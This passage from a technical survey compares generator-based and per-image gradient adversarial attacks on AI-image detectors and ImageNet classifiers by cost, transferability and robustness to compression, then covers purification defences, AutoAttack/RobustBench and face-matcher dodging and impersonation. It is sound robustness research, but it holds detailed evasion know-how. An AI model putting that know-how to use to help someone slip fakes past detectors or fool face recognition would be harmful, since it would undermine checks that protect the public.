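| D3 | 2 h 40 min | 15.78 s | 608 | 5.55 s | 1,730 |
| RINE | 2 h 48 min | 7.79 s | 1,296 | 2.16 s | 4,693 |
| SPAI | 3 h 15 min | 8.85 s | 1,322 | 2.35 s | 4,998 |
| GramNet | 47 min | 0.37 s | 7,956 | 0.49 s | 5,954 |

Once trained, Tricker takes about 0.013 seconds per image whichever detector it attacks, because it doesn't use the detector during the attack. The speed of the gradient attacks depends heavily on the detector. D3 uses a large vision transformer, while GramNet uses an 18-layer convolutional network whose gradients are quick to compute, and MIG is 43 times as fast on GramNet as on D3. One pass of Tricker's training is only 1.7 times as fast on GramNet, presumably because the attacker still has to train Tricker's own eight million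 weights. A generator is therefore most worthwhile against a large, slow detector.

The break-even point depends just as much on the choice of gradient attack. Tricker's training on D3 took about 131,000 gradient computations, enough for a ten-step PGD attack on 13,000 images. The break-even point with MIG is far lower because MIG computes many gradients at every step. Awad and colleagues don't report PGD's run time, but an attack ten times as fast as MIG would raise the break-even point on D3 from 608 to 6,121 images. A tester who only needs white-box results should compare Tricker with PGD, since PGD was already perfect on three of the four detectors.

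The formula also counts only one training run. If the attacker needs three runs to find good settings, the figure rises from 608 images to 1,823. The attacker may also have to retrain when the images change. When Tricker was trained only on images from the other four models and then used to attack D3 with BigGAN images, D3 still caught 42.58% of them. The attack transferred better in most other combinations. A per-image attack starts afresh with each image, so it needs no preparation for a new kind of image.

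Attacks designed for transfer are usually slower than ordinary iterative ones. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, timed several attacks on ResNet-50. MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to iterative FGSM so that each step partly continues in the previous direction, processed 43.5 images per second. GRA, which averages gradients at 20 nearby points in each of its ten steps, processed 4.7. RAP, which runs up to 400 steps and repeatedly searches for the change that would most weaken the attack, processed one image every four seconds. At these speeds, an hour spent training a generator could instead be used to attack about 157,000 images with MI-FGSM, 17,000 with GRA or 900 with RAP.

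*GENADA* describes a way to reduce the computation needed for training when gradients through the target are slow to compute. The attacker runs iterative FGSM once on the training inputs, saves the perturbations and trains the generator to imitate them. With 4,000 inputs and ten steps, this would take 40,000 gradient computations through the target, however long the generator then trains. But the generator learns from the saved perturbations and gets no feedback on whether its own outputs fool the target.

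### Compression, blurring and resizing

Images often change between the attacker and the classifier, for example when a website compresses an upload. Awad and colleagues applied four such changes to adversarial images and tested them on the same detector the images were made to fool. The table gives average recall, and lower recall again means a stronger attack.

| Processing after the attack | No attack | Tricker | MIG | MuMoDIG |
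|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.36% | 0.71% | 1.56% | 0.35% |
| JPEG compression, quality 75 | 55.07% | 32.15% | 0.46% | 2.78% |
| Gaussian blur | 86.08% | 59.24% | 25.37% | 37.09% |
| Reduction to half size | 81.09% | 24.67% | 2.70% | 1.46% |
| Enlargement to double size | 89.42% | 13.91% | 1.60% | 0.44% |

JPEG compression hardly affects the two gradient attacks but undoes about a third of Tricker's success. The averages after compression overstate the success of all three attacks, because compression alone lowers GramNet's recall from 93.54% to 0.48%. Excluding GramNet widens the gap between Tricker and the gradient attacks. Average recall after compression is then 73.3% with no attack, 42.8% with Tricker, 0.6% with MIG and 3.7% with MuMoDIG.

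Part of this gap comes from how Awad and colleagues averaged the results. Tricker's 0.71% covers only images from the image model it trained on, while its figures after processing average over all five image models, four of which it was not trained on. Some of the images would therefore have failed to fool the detector even without compression. Enlarging an image barely affects the detectors, yet recall on Tricker's enlarged images is 13.91%, which suggests that the change of image model accounts for a good part of the increase. Even if it accounted for all 13.91%, compression would still have added about 18 points.

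After compression, SPAI caught 10.81% of MuMoDIG's images and 37.89% of Tricker's. The size of the changes doesn't explain this difference, because MuMoDIG's changes against SPAI were smaller, with an RMSE of 1.71 levels compared with 6.16 for Tricker. Tricker was trained without compression, blurring or resizing, so its training didn't reward changes that survive them. An attacker could add these operations to the training loop, although Awad and colleagues didn't try this. The result may also depend on the generator's design. Merrigan and Smeaton's face attack survived blurring much better when they trained it with a discriminator, which Tricker doesn't have.

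Niu and colleagues' results also suggest that good gradient attacks still work after JPEG compression. They made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and averaged the success rate over nine models. With compression, GRA's average fell only from 73.4% to 72.8%, and MI-FGSM's from 36.5% to 33.5%. They didn't test any generators, so we can't tell from their experiment whether Tricker's weakness is typical of generators.

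### Transfer between detectors

The inequality applies to the model that supplies the loss. When the attacker trains on a surrogate and attacks a different target, a higher loss on the surrogate may not help, as the poor transfer of ten-step FGSM showed. A generator that is less effective than a gradient-based attack on the surrogate could therefore still be more effective on the target.

Tricker transferred less well than the gradient-based attacks MuMoDIG and MIG. Averaged over detectors that the attack had not used, recall was 67.96% with Tricker, 51.1% with MuMoDIG and 45.8% with MIG. Tricker's transfer between two detectors depended strongly on which one it was trained against. On images from unfamiliar image models, a Tricker trained against RINE reduced GramNet's recall to 6.20%, but one trained against GramNet left RINE's at 96.36%. GramNet relies on image texture and RINE on features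 from a large pretrained transformer, so an attack may be able to trick GramNet without changing the features RINE uses.

After JPEG compression, the average recall of unfamiliar detectors on Tricker's images fell to 54.78%, but it was only 55.07% on unattacked images that had also been compressed. On average, the transferred attack therefore added almost nothing to the effect of the compression. MIG still had some effect of its own, with recall at 46.37% under the same conditions.

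### Transfer between ImageNet classifiers

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues compares far more attacks, over a hundred, on 1,000 photographs of ImageNet subjects resized to 224 by 224 pixels. The perturbation budget is 16/255. Untargeted gradient attacks normally take ten steps and targeted ones 300, and the default surrogate is ResNet-50. The benchmark tests the attacks on eight undefended models and five defences. Four of the undefended models are convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 itself, and four are vision transformers or related designs.

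The table gives untargeted success rates on two transformers, Swin and ViT, and the average over all seven undefended models other than ResNet-50.

| Attack | Type | Swin | ViT | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | Generator | 94.1% | 53.5% | 87.5% |
| CDA | Generator | 68.7% | 38.3% | 76.7% |
| dSVA | Generator | 53.1% | 56.3% | 68.9% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 27.0% | 18.1% | 50.7% |
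| MI-FGSM | Per-image | 28.1% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| GRA | Per-image | 70.9% | 46.3% | 71.7% |
| MEF | Per-image | 88.3% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| DRA | Per-image, retrained surrogate | 86.4% | 75.3% | 88.2% |
| OPS | Per-image | 96.3% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

Whether generators transfer better than gradient-based attacks depends on which attacks are compared. LTP, the generator trained to push a surrogate's intermediate features apart, beats GRA by 23 points on Swin and 7 on ViT, so a comparison with only MI-FGSM and GRA would favour generators. However, MEF, which searches for perturbations whose neighbours also have a high loss, beats LTP on ViT by 15 points. DRA, which first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the data distribution more closely, beats LTP on ViT by 22. OPS, which combines image transformations with random perturbations, beats every generator on both models.

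*NAT* criticises iterative attacks for transferring poorly between very different architectures. This is true of the older attacks it cites, such as iterative FGSM, which reaches 15.7% on Swin and 7.5% on ViT, but it clearly isn't true of OPS. However, the strongest gradient attacks may need a great deal of computing, and Wang and colleagues report no run times, so the table doesn't show which attack transfers best for a given amount of computing.

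Comparing ILA with LTP suggests that training across many images can help attacks transfer. ILA, a per-image attack, starts from an existing adversarial example and increases the difference between its intermediate features and the original's. LTP trains a generator with much the same aim. ILA reaches 32.1% on Swin and 12.8% on ViT, far below LTP. A generator has to find changes that work on many images, which may prevent it from exploiting quirks of a single one. The two attacks also differ in other ways, such as their starting points, so the comparison is only weak evidence. BFA, a newer per-image attack on features, comes much closer to LTP, with 82.3% on Swin and 52.7% on ViT.

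Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks across categories, and the warning applies here. DRA, for example, is mainly a way to prepare a surrogate, so an attacker could run GRA on the surrogate it produces or train an LTP generator against that surrogate. The table ranks particular combinations, and a different pairing could change the order.

### What the generators had trained on

A per-image attack needs only the surrogate model and the image being attacked. A generator also needs a training set, and its results depend on how closely that set resembles the test images. Tricker trained on images from the same image model for its white-box results. With CDA, the choice of paintings, comics or ImageNet photographs as training data changed the fooling rate on VGG-16 by up to about eight percentage points.

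The benchmark's evaluation settings specify the test images, the models and the budget, but not the images used to train LTP or M3D, the targeted generator that trains against two disagreeing surrogates. If the generators trained on ImageNet photographs, they had an advantage over GRA. CDA's results differed by eight points between training sets, and an effect that large would be enough to explain LTP's lead over GRA on ViT, though not on Swin.

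The surrogate used for the generator attacks is also uncertain, because some of their results don't fit the benchmark's general setting of ResNet-50. GRA does best on ResNet-50, as expected, with 97.5% compared with 84.6% on VGG-16. GE-AdvGAN shows the reverse, with 68.1% on ResNet-50 and 90.1% on VGG-16. dSVA is designed to use two self-supervised transformers as surrogates, so ResNet-50 was probably an unseen model for it as well. Anyone citing the generator results as transfer from ResNet-50 should first check the benchmark's published code.

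### Targeted transfer

Targeted attacks transfer much less well, and the methods rank in a similar order. M3D produces the chosen label on 60.5% of images with Swin and 32.5% with ViT. These rates are about twice those of TTP, an earlier targeted generator, on Swin and four times on ViT. L2T, which learns at each step which combination of image transformations to apply before computing the gradient, has the best per-image results, with 84.3% on Swin and 41.5% on ViT. M3D beats L2T on VGG-16, by 89.2% to 80.5%. It also beats the strongest per-image attack that Wang and colleagues list as specifically targeted, which reaches 54.7% on Swin and 23.0% on ViT.

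On ResNet-50, L2T succeeds on every image and M3D on 88.5%. If ResNet-50 was M3D's surrogate, this gap is consistent with the inequality, because a search that runs 300 steps on one image fits the surrogate more closely than a single forward pass can.

The number of target labels complicates the comparison of how much computation the methods need. L2T runs 300 steps on each image but can target any label without preparation. M3D, like AdvGAN, would apparently need a separate generator for each label. The benchmark's test set specifies a target label for each photograph, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how many M3D generators they trained for these labels. M3D would have the clearest computational advantage when an attacker wants to give the same wrong label to a very large number of images.

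### Running the generator first

An attacker with white-box access can combine the two kinds of attack by running the generator on every image, checking the target model's outputs, and then running a gradient-based attack only on the images where the generator failed. The combined success rate can't be lower than the generator's own.

For example, MIG alone would need about 44 hours to attack the D3 detector with 10,000 AI-made images. Training Tricker takes 2 hours 40 minutes, and running it on all the images takes another two minutes. If D3 still caught 0.71% of them, which is Tricker's average across detectors, MIG would need about 19 minutes to attack the remaining 71, bringing the total to roughly three hours. For 100 images, MIG alone would finish in 26 minutes, long before Tricker had finished training.

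## Results against defended classifiers

Xiao and colleagues claimed that AdvGAN's adversarial examples fool defended classifiers more often than those of other attacks. Their results support this in 14 of 15 comparisons, but the success rates are low. AdvGAN fooled adversarially trained classifiers on 5.6% to 29.5% of images, compared with 95% to 99% for undefended classifiers.

### AdvGAN against adversarial training

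Xiao and colleagues tested three kinds of adversarial training. The oldest adds FGSM examples computed against the classifier's current state to the training data. Ensemble adversarial training also adds FGSM examples computed against two ordinary models with different architectures. Iterative adversarial training, from Mądry and colleagues, uses stronger examples that take many gradient steps to compute.

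The attacker in these tests doesn't know about the defence. Xiao and colleagues train AdvGAN against an undefended model, then test its images on a defended model with the same architecture. They call the attack semi-white-box because the generator was trained with access to the undefended model's weights. Against the defended model, it is a transfer attack with the undefended model as the surrogate.

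| Target | No defence | FGSM training | Ensemble training | Iterative training | Best rival, iterative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST model A | 97.9% | 8.0% | 6.3% | 5.6% | 4.4% |
| MNIST model B | 97.1% | 7.2% | 5.8% | 6.6% | 9.0% |
| MNIST model C | 98.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 12.6% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-32 | 94.7% | 16.0% | 14.3% | 29.5% | 22.8% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet-34 | 99.3% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 14.9% |

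The GAN attack was compared with FGSM and a per-image optimisation attack, and it lost only to FGSM on model B. But its success rate fell from 97.9% to 5.6%, so it mostly failed despite ranking well. The more natural reading of the table is that adversarial training worked against all three attacks.

The CIFAR-10 figures probably also include many errors that the classifiers would make without an attack, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists a 2019 ResNet-50 that classifies 87.03% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. If the defended Wide ResNet had the same accuracy and the success rate counts any wrong label, about 13 of AdvGAN's 20.8 points were errors the classifier would make anyway, and the attack succeeded on about 9% of the images it would otherwise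 classify correctly. This matters less on MNIST, where adversarially trained models can keep about 99% accuracy.

In a second test, the attacker did not have model B's weights. AdvGAN trained against a copy of model B made by dynamic distillation, and its images fooled the three defended versions of model B on 10.3% to 12.2% of attempts. With model B's actual weights, it had managed only 5.8% to 7.2%. This unexpected improvement may be due to the copy's architecture, which was the same as model C's, since AdvGAN's examples against model C were also the most successful against the defences. The rival attacks succeeded on only 2.4% to 3.5% of attempts, but they transferred their examples from model A, whereas AdvGAN could query the undefended model B. In the same kind of comparison on CIFAR-10, AdvGAN led FGSM by only 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points.

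### The MNIST challenge

AdvGAN's best-known result against a defence comes from a contest, *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). The organisers trained a network with iterative adversarial training, published its architecture and training code, and kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted altered copies of all 10,000 MNIST test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The organisers ranked entries by the network's accuracy on the altered digits, so lower accuracy meant a better attack.

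AdvGAN's entry in September 2017 reduced the network's accuracy to 92.76%, with 724 digits misclassified. The runner-up, a PGD attack computed on three adversarially trained copies of the network, caused 646 errors. AdvGAN still ranks first, but only because the organisers closed the list on 15 October 2017, three weeks after its entry. Its rank is therefore weak evidence of how it compares with later black-box attacks.

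After the organisers released the secret weights, they opened a second ranking for white-box attacks, which ran until 2022. These are some of the entries:

| Attack | Submitted | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | November 2017 | 96.36% |
| PGD, 100 steps | November 2017 | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | November 2017 | 89.62% |
| First-order attack with the best target label | May 2018 | 88.85% |
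| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | January 2020 | 88.25% |
| Guided Local Attack | August 2021 | 88.00% |

AdvGAN isn't on this list. Its white-box figure of 88.93% is for a different network, which the organisers trained with the same method and published at the start. If the two networks are about equally robust, AdvGAN would rank thirteenth, a little ahead of PGD with restarts.

The list also helps to explain AdvGAN's lead over PGD in its own paper, where the public network kept 93.66% accuracy under PGD. On the secret network, fifty restarts lowered accuracy under PGD by 2.9 points. Most of AdvGAN's 4.7-point lead could therefore have come from comparing it with a short PGD run. AdvGAN still did well for an attack that needs only one forward pass per digit, since PGD with 50 restarts needs up to 5,000 gradient computations. The test digits are public, so a contestant could train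 a generator on the same images it would later attack. Xiao and colleagues don't say which images they used.

The best white-box attacks of the next four years lowered the accuracy by only another 1.6 points. Twelve entries from nine submitters, who used quite different methods, all reduced it to between 88.0% and 88.9%, so the network's true robustness is probably not much lower.

### Five defences in the 2026 benchmark

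The transfer benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests generators from many later papers on ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255. It includes five defences:

- **Adversarial training (AT):** a classifier trained with a fast, single-step method.
- **HGD:** a denoising network that cleans the image. Its training rewards cleaned images that give a classifier the same high-level features as the original.
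- **Randomised smoothing (RS):** a classifier that labels many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and returns the most common answer.
- **NRP:** a network trained to purify images before classification.
- **DiffPure:** a diffusion model that adds noise to the image and then removes it, in the hope of removing the perturbation along with it.

The table gives untargeted success rates, which count every wrong answer.

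| Attack | AT | HGD | RS | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| LTP (generator) | 41.1% | 97.3% | 29.4% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| CDA (generator) | 42.1% | 94.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN (generator) | 41.2% | 73.5% | 36.0% | 59.8% | 45.3% |
| dSVA (generator) | 42.5% | 72.7% | 33.2% | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| DRA (per-image, retrained surrogate) | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
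| OPS (per-image) | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

LTP fools classifiers defended by HGD about as often as it fools undefended convolutional networks. HGD does stop iterative FGSM, but that attack's fine, model-specific noise transfers badly even without a defence. Tests that used only such attacks would have made HGD look excellent.

NRP's results depend heavily on the generator. After NRP, 70.8% of CDA's images still fooled the classifier, but only 15.3% of dSVA's did, although dSVA has the highest success rate of the four generators against DiffPure. A generator's rank on undefended models is a poor guide to its rank against a purifier. LTP, for example, is far ahead of GE-AdvGAN on undefended networks but far behind it against DiffPure.

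### How much of the 41.1% is ordinary error

LTP appears to fool the adversarially trained model on 41.1% of images. Iterative FGSM, one of the weakest transfer attacks in the benchmark, reaches 39.7%, a difference of only 14 images in 1,000. Since a weak attack does almost as well, the classifier probably got most of the images counted as fooled wrong before the attack.

The benchmark's attack tables have no row for unaltered images, but they cite the method behind the model. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained ImageNet classifiers with this method at two budgets:

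| Training budget | Ordinary accuracy | Ordinary error | Accuracy under white-box PGD at the same budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.90% | 39.10% | 43.43% |
| 4/255 | 55.45% | 44.55% | 30.18% |

If the error rate without an attack is 39.1%, LTP's corrected success rate is (41.1 − 39.1) / 60.9, or 3.3%. If that error rate is 44.55%, the formula gives a negative number, because LTP's uncorrected success rate of 41.1% is lower than the error rate without an attack.

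Neither figure is exact for the benchmark, because Wang and colleagues don't specify which version of the model they used, and their 1,000 images are not the ones on which Wong and colleagues measured accuracy. If the model was the 2/255 version and the benchmark's images were a random sample of equal difficulty, its error on them would probably be between 36% and 42%. LTP's corrected rate would then be between zero and 8%. Easier images would make the true rate higher. But ADA, another generator attack in the benchmark, scores only 38.4% on this model, so the ordinary error is unlikely to be far above that, and a large share of the model's errors must be independent of the attack.

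Targeted attacks give a cleaner check, because an ordinary error rarely matches the attacker's chosen label. The two best targeted generators, M3D and TTP, each succeed on only 0.2% of images against the adversarially trained model. M3D reaches 32.5% on an undefended vision transformer, so its perturbations can transfer to an unfamiliar architecture, but they hardly ever work against this defence.

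The same reasoning applies to randomised smoothing. Iterative FGSM scores 26.2% and LTP 29.4%, so LTP again probably contributes a few points. But against HGD, iterative FGSM scores only 5.9%, so nearly all of LTP's 97.3% must be due to the attack.

**DRA**, by contrast, reached 70.8% on the adversarially trained model, which corresponds to a corrected rate of about 52% if the ordinary error is 39.1%. The damage is roughly what Wong and colleagues measured with white-box PGD at the training budget, which raised the error to between 57% and 70%. DRA needed no access to the model but used a budget four to eight times as large.

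This result shows that the adversarially trained model doesn't resist all transferred perturbations of 16/255, so such resistance can't explain the generators' failure. OPS even succeeds on it in 45.2% of targeted attacks, which can't be ordinary classification error. The problem is more likely the surrogate. An ordinarily trained classifier responds to faint patterns that an adversarially trained one has learned to ignore, and training a generator against the ordinary kind doesn't penalize it for using those patterns. DRA's retrained surrogate may avoid this problem. The benchmark doesn't include generators trained against that surrogate or an adversarially trained one, which would show whether generators can benefit in the same way.

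### Purification with a GAN

A defender can also use a GAN. Defense-GAN, which Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa proposed in 2018, trains an ordinary GAN on clean images and then replaces every incoming image with the closest one that the generator can produce:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

The classifier receives $G(z^*)$ instead of $x$. The idea is that the generator has learned to produce only natural images, so it can't reproduce an adversarial perturbation. The search for $z^*$ uses gradient descent from several random starting points, which makes the defence slow. With ten starts of 200 steps each, classifying one image would take 2,000 gradient computations.

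A two-pixel example shows both the idea and its weakness. Suppose the generator can only produce images whose two pixels are equal. The closest such image to any input sets both pixels to the input's average. A classifier computes the score $5x_2 - 3x_1$ and labels an image "A" when the score is above 1.1. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1, and people would label every image in the table "A".

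| Input | Pixels | Score without purification | Purified pixels | Score after purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 |
| FGSM | 0.7, 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Search among the generator's images | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |

FGSM changes the image in the direction that lowers the score fastest, but purification removes that change completely. An attacker who knows about the purifier looks instead for a change that lowers the score less but that purification doesn't remove. The generator can already produce the image (0.5, 0.5), so purification doesn't alter it and the classifier mislabels it. This adaptive attack is closely related to the search for adversarial latent vectors that Song and colleagues used against certified defences.

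Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked Defense-GAN on MNIST in 2018. They found adversarial examples among the images its generator can produce, so the defence would fail even if its search always found the generated image closest to the input. In practice the search often returns a different image, which made Defense-GAN a little harder to attack. They then built a second attack that runs Defense-GAN normally but computes gradients as if it returned the image unchanged. This attack succeeded 45% of the time. It didn't break Defense-GAN completely, but it showed that the defence was weaker than its first tests suggested.

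Later attacks had also broken earlier defences. RobustML, an online register, lists the claims made for published defences next to outside analyses of them. One entry is defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened outputs. Its developers claimed that an attacker could change the network's predictions on MNIST only 0.45% of the time, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded on every image. In 2018, Xiao and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks had defeated most defences that process the input before classifying it.

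### Diffusion models as purifiers

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs in this role as well. DiffPure adds enough random noise to an image to mask a small perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise step by step. DiffPure doesn't have to search for a latent vector, and it works on everyday photographs, which a GAN trained on MNIST can't reproduce.

Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, but with too much, the diffusion model has to fill in missing details, and the cleaned image may no longer show the same kind of bird. Broad, smooth changes like those from LTA are the hardest to remove, because noise that hides them also hides the content of the picture.

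In the benchmark, OPS causes errors on 88.9% of the images defended by DiffPure at 16/255, without using any information about the purifier. An attacker with full access could also run OPS, so DiffPure's accuracy against such an attacker can be at most 11.1% on those images. This doesn't refute claims about smaller perturbations, such as the 4/255 budget in Croce and colleagues' example of an ImageNet test. But it shows that the low error rates for iterative FGSM (8.7%) and LTP (26.0%) reflect the choice of attack more than the strength of the defence.

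White-box tests at small budgets are difficult to run correctly. An attacker has to compute gradients through dozens of denoising steps, and an error or a memory-saving shortcut can make the defence look stronger than it is. Purification is also random, so if an adversarial image survives it 20% of the time, a test that purifies the image once will usually count it as a failure. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success. A tester should therefore report both the success rate for a single attempt and the rate for the number of attempts the real system allows.

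### Why AutoAttack and RobustBench are the usual test

An attack gives only an upper limit on a classifier's robustness. If it leaves 92% of images correctly labelled, the true figure is 92% or lower, and a better attack may lower the estimate. A defended classifier should therefore be judged by the lowest accuracy that any attack can reach. FGSM alone would have put the MNIST challenge network's accuracy at 96.36%, eight points above the figure from the best attack.

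Generators are badly suited to testing defended classifiers. A low success rate may only show that the generator is weak, and each new classifier needs its own generator. Croce and colleagues rank 75 defended models in the largest CIFAR-10 category, so testing that category alone would take 75 generators.

RobustBench instead runs AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks that need no tuning, on every model. The software's own tutorial shows how the ensemble works, using 50 images and a cheaper version with only two of the attacks:

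1. The classifier labels 46 of the 50 images correctly, an accuracy of 92%.
2. The first attack, a refinement of PGD that uses cross-entropy, fools it on 19 of those 46. The accuracy falls to 54%.
3. The second attack, the same method with a different loss, tries the 27 images that are left and fools the classifier on one more. The result is 52%.

An ordinary PGD attack on the same 50 images left 58%, so it missed three that the ensemble found.

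The ranking accepts only classifiers that have generally non-zero gradients, give the same answer every time for the same input and run no optimisation while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences without these properties often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. They exempt defences with a mathematical guarantee, such as randomised smoothing, from this criticism. Defense-GAN and DiffPure can both give different answers for the same input, and Defense-GAN also runs an optimisation while classifying, so claims that a purifier is robust need a test designed for that purifier.

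They also accept outside evaluations with adaptive attacks and list the lowest known accuracy for each model. AutoAttack is a standard first test, but a good score on it does not prove that a model is robust. A generator could be a useful additional attack if it fooled the model on images where all the other attacks had failed.

In the ranking bundled with the software, whose newest entries are from 2024, the best model labels 93.68% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. An ordinary classifier labels 94.78% correctly without an attack and none under attack. Defences have improved a great deal, but changes that are hard to see still lower the best model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

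### Training a classifier against its own generator

Xiao and colleagues suggested that AdvGAN could make adversarial training better, since it produces adversarial examples so quickly. Iterative adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

and approximates the inner maximum with PGD for each image. The alternative trains a generator alongside the classifier:

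$$\min_\theta \max_G \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[L(\theta, x + G(x), y)\right]$$

The target classifier, which is frozen in AdvGAN, is now trained alongside the generator and replaces the discriminator. The generator learns to raise the classifier's loss, and the classifier learns to lower it on the generator's latest outputs.

Lee, Han and Lee tried this in *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (2017). Their generator turns the gradient of the classifier's loss for each image into a perturbation, making it a learned version of FGSM. They reported more resistance to adversarial perturbations and fewer errors on ordinary CIFAR images, where the method worked better than dropout, a standard way to prevent overfitting. In *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019), Wang and Yu trained a perturbation generator jointly with the classifier. Their classifiers resisted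 black-box attacks about as well as those trained with PGD or ensemble adversarial training. This is a modest result, because a transferred attack is usually much weaker than one that uses the classifier's own gradients.

Rob-GAN, which Liu and Hsieh introduced in 2018, is often grouped with these methods, but its perturbations come from a gradient attack. Its generator produces new images, as in an ordinary GAN. The discriminator is trained both to recognise fake images and to classify real images that the attack has altered. Liu and Hsieh reported a more robust classifier than PGD training produced, as well as better generated images. Since Rob-GAN relies on a gradient attack during training, its results don't show that a generator can replace one.

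A perturbation generator may be a weaker attack to train against than PGD, since the inequality in the comparison with gradient-based attacks implies that its loss can't exceed that of a perfect per-image search. But Wong and colleagues found that training against a weak attack can be enough. They trained classifiers with single-step FGSM, starting each step from a random point within the budget, and then tested them with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. On MNIST, the FGSM-trained classifier was 88.77% accurate at a budget of 0.3, compared with 89.90% for a PGD-trained one. At a budget of 0.1, an exact calculation confirmed that the two were almost equally robust (96.8% and 96.7%).

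The variety of the perturbations mattered more. When Wong and colleagues used steps so large that every perturbation lay on the edge of the allowed range, accuracy under PGD could suddenly collapse to zero, which they call catastrophic overfitting. The classifier had learned to resist only the perturbations it saw in training. Training against a generator with one output per image carries a similar risk. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that their generator learned to change each pixel by the maximum amount, the same narrow kind of perturbation that caused the collapse. Adding random numbers to the generator's input or random noise to the image might help, but the defender would still have to use PGD to check for the problem.

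Fast single-step training also removed the main practical reason for using a generator. Wong and colleagues measured how long it took to train a CIFAR-10 classifier to 45% accuracy under PGD:

| Training method | Passes over the data | Time |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with seven steps, original settings | 205 | 4,966 minutes |
| PGD with seven steps, faster settings | 10 | 17.5 minutes |
| FGSM with a random start, faster settings | 15 | 6.3 minutes |

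Most of the time saved came from a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which are unrelated to the attack. A faster attack could still save about 11 minutes. FGSM training needs two backward passes through the classifier for each batch, one for the perturbation and one for the weights. A generator trained in alternation with the classifier needs the same two passes, plus the computation to update its own weights, so it would probably be slower than FGSM.

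None of the three methods appears among the 75 defended CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench. The most similar method there is LAS-AT, from 2022, which learns to choose the attack's settings during training. Its best model reaches 57.61% robust accuracy.

Generative models have been more successful as a source of extra training images. Among the WideResNet-70-16 classifiers listed on RobustBench, a 2020 version trained without extra data classifies 57.14% of images correctly under attack. A 2021 version also trained on images from a diffusion model reaches 66.10%, and a 2023 version trained with images from a better diffusion model reaches 70.69%. The versions differ in other ways too, so the images may not account for the whole improvement. Like Rob-GAN's generator, the diffusion models produce new images, while a gradient attack produces the perturbations.

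## Face recognition and printed objects

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. Because people join and leave the database all the time, most face recognition systems instead compare two photographs and accept them as the same person if they are similar enough. An attacker therefore has to move the similarity score past the operator's cut-off.

An attack can also use a printed object in front of a camera, which is harder than altering an image file. The main GAN studies address either this difficulty or that of fooling systems that compare faces without a fixed list of people. Researchers tested attacks on those systems only with image files, while the best-known physical attack, which used printed eyeglass frames, fooled classifiers that had a fixed list.

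### Similarity scores and thresholds

A face matcher is a network that turns each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the face. Its training places photographs of the same person close together. To compare photographs $a$ and $b$, with embeddings $e(a)$ and $e(b)$, many systems compute the cosine similarity

$$s(a, b) = \frac{e(a) \cdot e(b)}{\|e(a)\| \, \|e(b)\|}$$

and accept the pair as a match if the score reaches a threshold.

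In dodging, which some papers call obfuscation, the attacker's altered photograph $x'$ must not match the attacker's own photograph on file. In impersonation, it must match a particular other person. If $x$ is the unaltered photograph and $y$ is a photograph of the target person, a generator can minimise the similarity score $s(x, x')$ for dodging or $1 - s(y, x')$ for impersonation. Neither loss contains the threshold, so training keeps changing the score after the attack has succeeded, whereas the margin loss with $\kappa = 0$ stops decreasing as soon as the label flips.

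Operators usually choose the threshold from the false-match rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts. For ArcFace, a widely used matcher, Deb, Zhang and Jain (2019), in *AdvFaces*, measured a false-match rate of 0.1% at a threshold of 0.28. A looser threshold helps impersonators and hinders dodgers, as two invented scores show:

| Attack | Score | Threshold of 0.28 | Threshold of 0.20 |
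|---|---|---|---|
| Dodging, compared with the attacker's own photograph | 0.25 | Succeeds | Fails |
| Impersonation, compared with the target's photograph | 0.25 | Fails | Succeeds |

The success rate of an impersonation attack means little without the system's false-match rate, which is how often impersonation should succeed with no attack. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, a stranger's unaltered photograph would match about ten people in a database of 10,000 by chance, so matching at least one person in a large database is much easier than matching one chosen person.

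An attacker can impersonate a target without dodging recognition as themselves, because a face matcher can accept one photograph as two people. With a threshold of 0.28, an altered photograph that scores 0.35 against the target and 0.60 against the attacker matches both. This can't happen with a classifier that outputs a single label.

### AdvFaces on five matchers

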